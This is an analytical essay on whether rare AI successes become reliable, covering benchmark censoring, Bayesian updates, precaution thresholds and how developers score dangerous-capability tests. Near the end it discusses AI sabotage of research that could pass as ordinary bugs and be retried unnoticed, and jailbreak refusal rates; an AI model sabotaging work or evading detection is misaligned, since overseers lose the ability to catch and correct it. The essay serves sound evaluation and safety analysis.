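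Later models also differ from earlier ones in several ways at once, including newer data, better algorithms and more post-training, so a trend over time reflects real progress without identifying its cause. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) makes this point when it removes the effect of release dates from benchmark scores to see what the scores still have in common. For the stalled tasks, some of the causes are known. Progress stalled for five years on ARC-AGI-1 and for two on scrambled planning, until models that reason in writing appeared. ARC-AGI-3 came out after that change, and much of what models still needed for it was a harness that let them remember.

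Summaries would be the best test between the two readings, because most of the other features are in place and only the checker is clearly missing. If more than 95% of the summaries that the flagship models of late 2026 write of the same articles contain no unsupported claims, and developers had no better checker to train them with, then time and general progress were enough.

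## How much do stalled tasks weaken a low success rate as a warning?

Suppose testers find that a new model can break into a well-defended computer network in 2% of attempts. If rare successes usually become reliable, the developer should prepare now for a model that does this routinely. The stalled tasks make the 2% a weaker warning because they show that rare successes sometimes stay rare. How much weaker depends on how often that happens, which a forecaster can't calculate from a collection of stalled tasks alone.

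### Why a list of stalls misleads

A task gets onto a list of AI failures because models keep failing at it, while tasks on which success rose smoothly from 5% to 95% attract little attention. An estimate based on such a list would therefore overstate how often progress stalls, just as a survey of a hospital ward would miss the patients who had recovered and gone home.

Solved tasks also become less visible, because companies tend to report a benchmark less often or drop it once their models do well on it. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) found this pattern among 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models.

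A task that is unsolved today may be solved next year. Statisticians call such a case censored, because observation ends before the outcome is known. Deveci and Ataman counted a benchmark as solved once a model from any of the three companies had scored 80%. By that standard 27 were solved and 25 were not, but most of the unsolved benchmarks were recent. Fifteen dated from 2025, the year of the study, and eight from 2024. The two older ones both tested understanding of video.

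Deveci and Ataman conclude that models had solved nearly all the benchmarks from before 2025. That is too strong. The share is at most 73%, because 10 unsolved benchmarks date from before 2025 and only 27 benchmarks of any date were solved. A score of 80% is also well short of reliability.

A standard correction for censoring can be shown with invented numbers. Of 100 tasks with rare successes, 30 become reliable within a year. Another 20 joined the list only a year ago, so their second-year results are unknown. Of the remaining 50, half become reliable in the second year. Simple counting gives 55 out of 100, which treats the 20 tasks with unknown results as failures. The correction uses only the 50 tasks with known results to estimate the second-year rate. Since 70% of tasks are not yet reliable after the first year, and 50% of those tracked through the second year are still not reliable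 at its end, an estimated 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% remain unreliable after two years and 65% become reliable.

A fair base rate would need a sample chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. Researchers would choose a broad field, set the threshold for "reliable" at the start, and add every task in the field when a model first succeeded in, say, 1 to 10% of attempts. They would then test each new generation on the same items with the same tools and grader, even after developers lost interest. They would count tasks still below that threshold at the end as censored. They would also have to group tasks that a single advance could solve, or one change in training would look like several independent successes.

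Nobody seems to have built such a sample. The study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues is perhaps the closest, but it drew heavily on developers' own reports and generally required a benchmark to appear in at least five of them, which favours tests developers care about. It also used scores from a single point in time. Akhtar and colleagues recommend tracking scores continuously to distinguish lasting plateaus from temporary ones.

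### A worked update

Even without a base rate, Bayes' rule shows how far a stall should move a forecast. All the numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster considers 1,000 tasks on which models occasionally succeed and expects 800 of them to become reliable eventually. Three flat generations in a row occur in 10% of the tasks that will break through and 60% of those that will not. That makes 80 flat runs among the 800 and 120 among the other 200. The chance that a task with a flat run will become reliable is therefore

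$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = 40\%.$$

The stall has halved the forecast from 80% to 40%, but the answer depends heavily on the assumed 10%.

| Forecast before the stall | Flat runs in 10% of eventual breakthroughs | In 30% | In 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76% | 90% | 94% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% | 77% |
| 50% | 14% | 33% | 45% |

Faulty tests move the answer towards the right of the table, because they can keep scores flat whether or not the models are improving. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) argued that successes on well-designed tests are much more reliable evidence than failures. It also argued that there was little basis for predicting whether or when models would overcome their weaknesses.

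Stalled progress on a task justifies a lower forecast for that task. Slow progress on reading clocks is a poor reason to lower a forecast about computer break-ins, unless the two tasks are hard for the same reason.

A list of stalled tasks is still useful if someone records it at a known date and others track the tasks afterward, because the share later solved directly estimates the 40%. A 2024 forum post comes close to being such a list, though it is very short.

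### A forecast from 2024

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2024, examined whether language models could reason carefully, step by step, in unfamiliar situations. If they could not, and neither larger models nor added tools would fix this, dangerous AI was at least one major breakthrough away, and forecasts that extended existing trends would put its arrival too early. The author found the failures at planning with scrambled names, scheduling trips and meetings, and solving ARC puzzles most convincing.

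The post also gave reasons for doubt. Critics had repeatedly declared some task impossible for language models shortly before a new model did it. The researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had suggested that the failures were only a matter of reliability, because small error rates add up over many steps. The scrambled problems were also needlessly hard to read, with phrases such as "pain object" that break English grammar.

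The evidence weakened quickly. A commenter pointed out that the scheduling paper was full of errors. In September, Valmeekam and colleagues reported that o1-preview partly succeeded with scrambled names. The model also scored 21.2% on a public set of ARC puzzles, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, did about as well as o1-preview.

*LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (November 2024) put the probability that AI systems built on the current design would do original AI research at 80%, up from an earlier 65%. It put the chance that language models would reach 85% on ARC unaided before hybrid systems did at only 20%, up from 10%. A preview of o3 passed 85% the following month, using a very large amount of computation.

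One commenter objected to the update, saying that reasoning about toy problems does not show that a model can cope with the real world, where much of the complexity has never been written down. Another pointed to a new benchmark on which no model scored above 5 to 10%. The author replied that o1-preview was still unreliable, and that the claim was only that it had removed the best evidence that language models could not reason generally at all.

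Eighteen months later, the author wrote that essentially all of that evidence had stopped applying to the leading models within four months. That overstates the change on ARC, where 21% was still a low score in November 2024, but later models solved those puzzles too. The three failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because one rested on a faulty paper and much of the progress on the other two came from the same change, training models to reason in writing.

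Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* replies to people who infer from the limits of language models that advanced AI is far off. Even if a new approach is necessary, the wait depends on how new it has to be. The essay's landmarks include the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and written reasoning in 2024. On that record, the wait for one more breakthrough could be a few years.

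The author later went further in *General Reasoning in LLMs*, treating the question as answered and citing METR's research for the expectation that models will probably come to do reliably what they now do unreliably. That evidence supports only part of the claim, because even the stricter measure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed 80% of the time.

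### False alarms and missed warnings

Whether a forecast of 40% should lead to different action from one of 80% depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $F$ be the cost of taking precautions against an ability that never becomes reliable, and $M$ the cost of taking none against one that does. If the probability that it becomes reliable is $p$, precautions are worthwhile when $pM > (1-p)F$, or

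$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If a missed warning is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for taking precautions is 5%, and the developer should take them at both 40% and 80%. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and the stall changes what the developer should do. A stall is therefore a better argument against a precaution that would do a lot of harm if it proved unnecessary, such as halting development, than against one that would do little, such as testing more often.

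Some recent alarms have been confirmed and others have not. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think gave dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Further analysis found that the model was below the critical level.

OpenAI's alarm about GPT-6 Astra proved correct. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the model. It paused internal work with the model if that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The precautions delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and OpenAI expected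 the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including network defense. These delays and interruptions are mostly temporary, whereas a developer can't undo an attack. However, neither alarm was a simple case of a low success rate, and Astra had a perfect score on one test of writing exploits.

Warnings can also come late because nobody is running the right test. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models testing as a way to estimate a lower bound on what AI systems can do. In the model, competition between developers and uncertainty about the pace of progress can leave too few resources for good tests or prevent anyone from acting on the results. The paper recommends dividing effort between tests near the current level of ability, to track steady progress, and tests of much more dangerous abilities, to limit how long a sudden jump can go unnoticed.

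### When an unreliable ability is enough

An attacker doesn't need a reliable model if attempts are cheap and failures do no harm to the attacker. At a 1% success rate, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, and a program that breaks into a test copy of the target shows immediately that it works. A permanent stall at 1% would offer the target little protection. (As with benchmark problems, this holds only if the 1% applies to each target and is not an average over easy and impossible ones.)

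Failures that carry a risk change the calculation. If each failed attempt has a probability $c$ of getting the attacker caught, the chance of succeeding first is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)c}.$$

With $p$ = 1% and $c$ = 5%, this is only 17%. A low success rate is therefore more reassuring for attacks on a monitored network, or for laboratory work where each failure uses up scarce material.

A model that acts as a safeguard has to succeed every time, so the arithmetic is reversed. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had that chance of being refused, Astra would refuse all of ten attempts 41% of the time and all of 50 about 1% of the time. To have a 95% chance of refusing all 50, it could fail on no more than about one attempt in 1,000. OpenAI has other safeguards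 behind the model's refusals, so these are not an attacker's actual odds.

One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this stricter scoring. An attacker gets $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI also cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

If AI agents remain inconsistent, that will hurt attackers who can retry freely less than defenders who depend on a model to catch every attempt.

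### How developers and evaluators treat low scores

Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro treats unreliability differently depending on the danger. For hacking, a challenge counts as solved if even one of 10 to 200 attempts succeeds. Under this rule, a challenge that the model solves 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of counting as solved after 10 attempts and an 87% chance after 200.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which triggered a warning. It completed none of 13 newer ones, each a full attack in several stages, and Google concluded that the model was below the critical level. A model can complete most of the stages in such a test and still score zero. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends measuring gradual progress, for example with milestones within a task, over a simple pass or fail.

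The same report treats unreliability as reassuring when it assesses sabotage of AI research. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step attempts. Google's experts agreed that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way on its own. Taking reassurance from unreliability is reasonable if someone would notice a failed attempt. But if failed sabotage looks like an ordinary programming mistake, the model could try again at little risk, and the rule for hacking would be better.

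Developers also leave a margin for future progress. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level to flag a model if that level might be reached before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress speeds up. It may also revise a threshold if a model that triggers an alert proves to be far from the critical level, so a false alarm need not lead to permanent restrictions.

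Under an early version of Anthropic's policy, a model met the condition for stricter safeguards if it could complete half of a set of tasks on acting autonomously, even if it succeeded at each in only 10% of attempts. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, which summarises the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a shift in February 2026 from fixed thresholds towards overall judgements of risk. Mythos Preview had reached the top of many specific tests, so the scores alone could no longer determine its risk. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) likewise gives an overall conclusion, that catastrophic risk remains low with current safeguards.

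*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts at 10 long hacking scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios, which is a better guide than the average to what a patient attacker could achieve.
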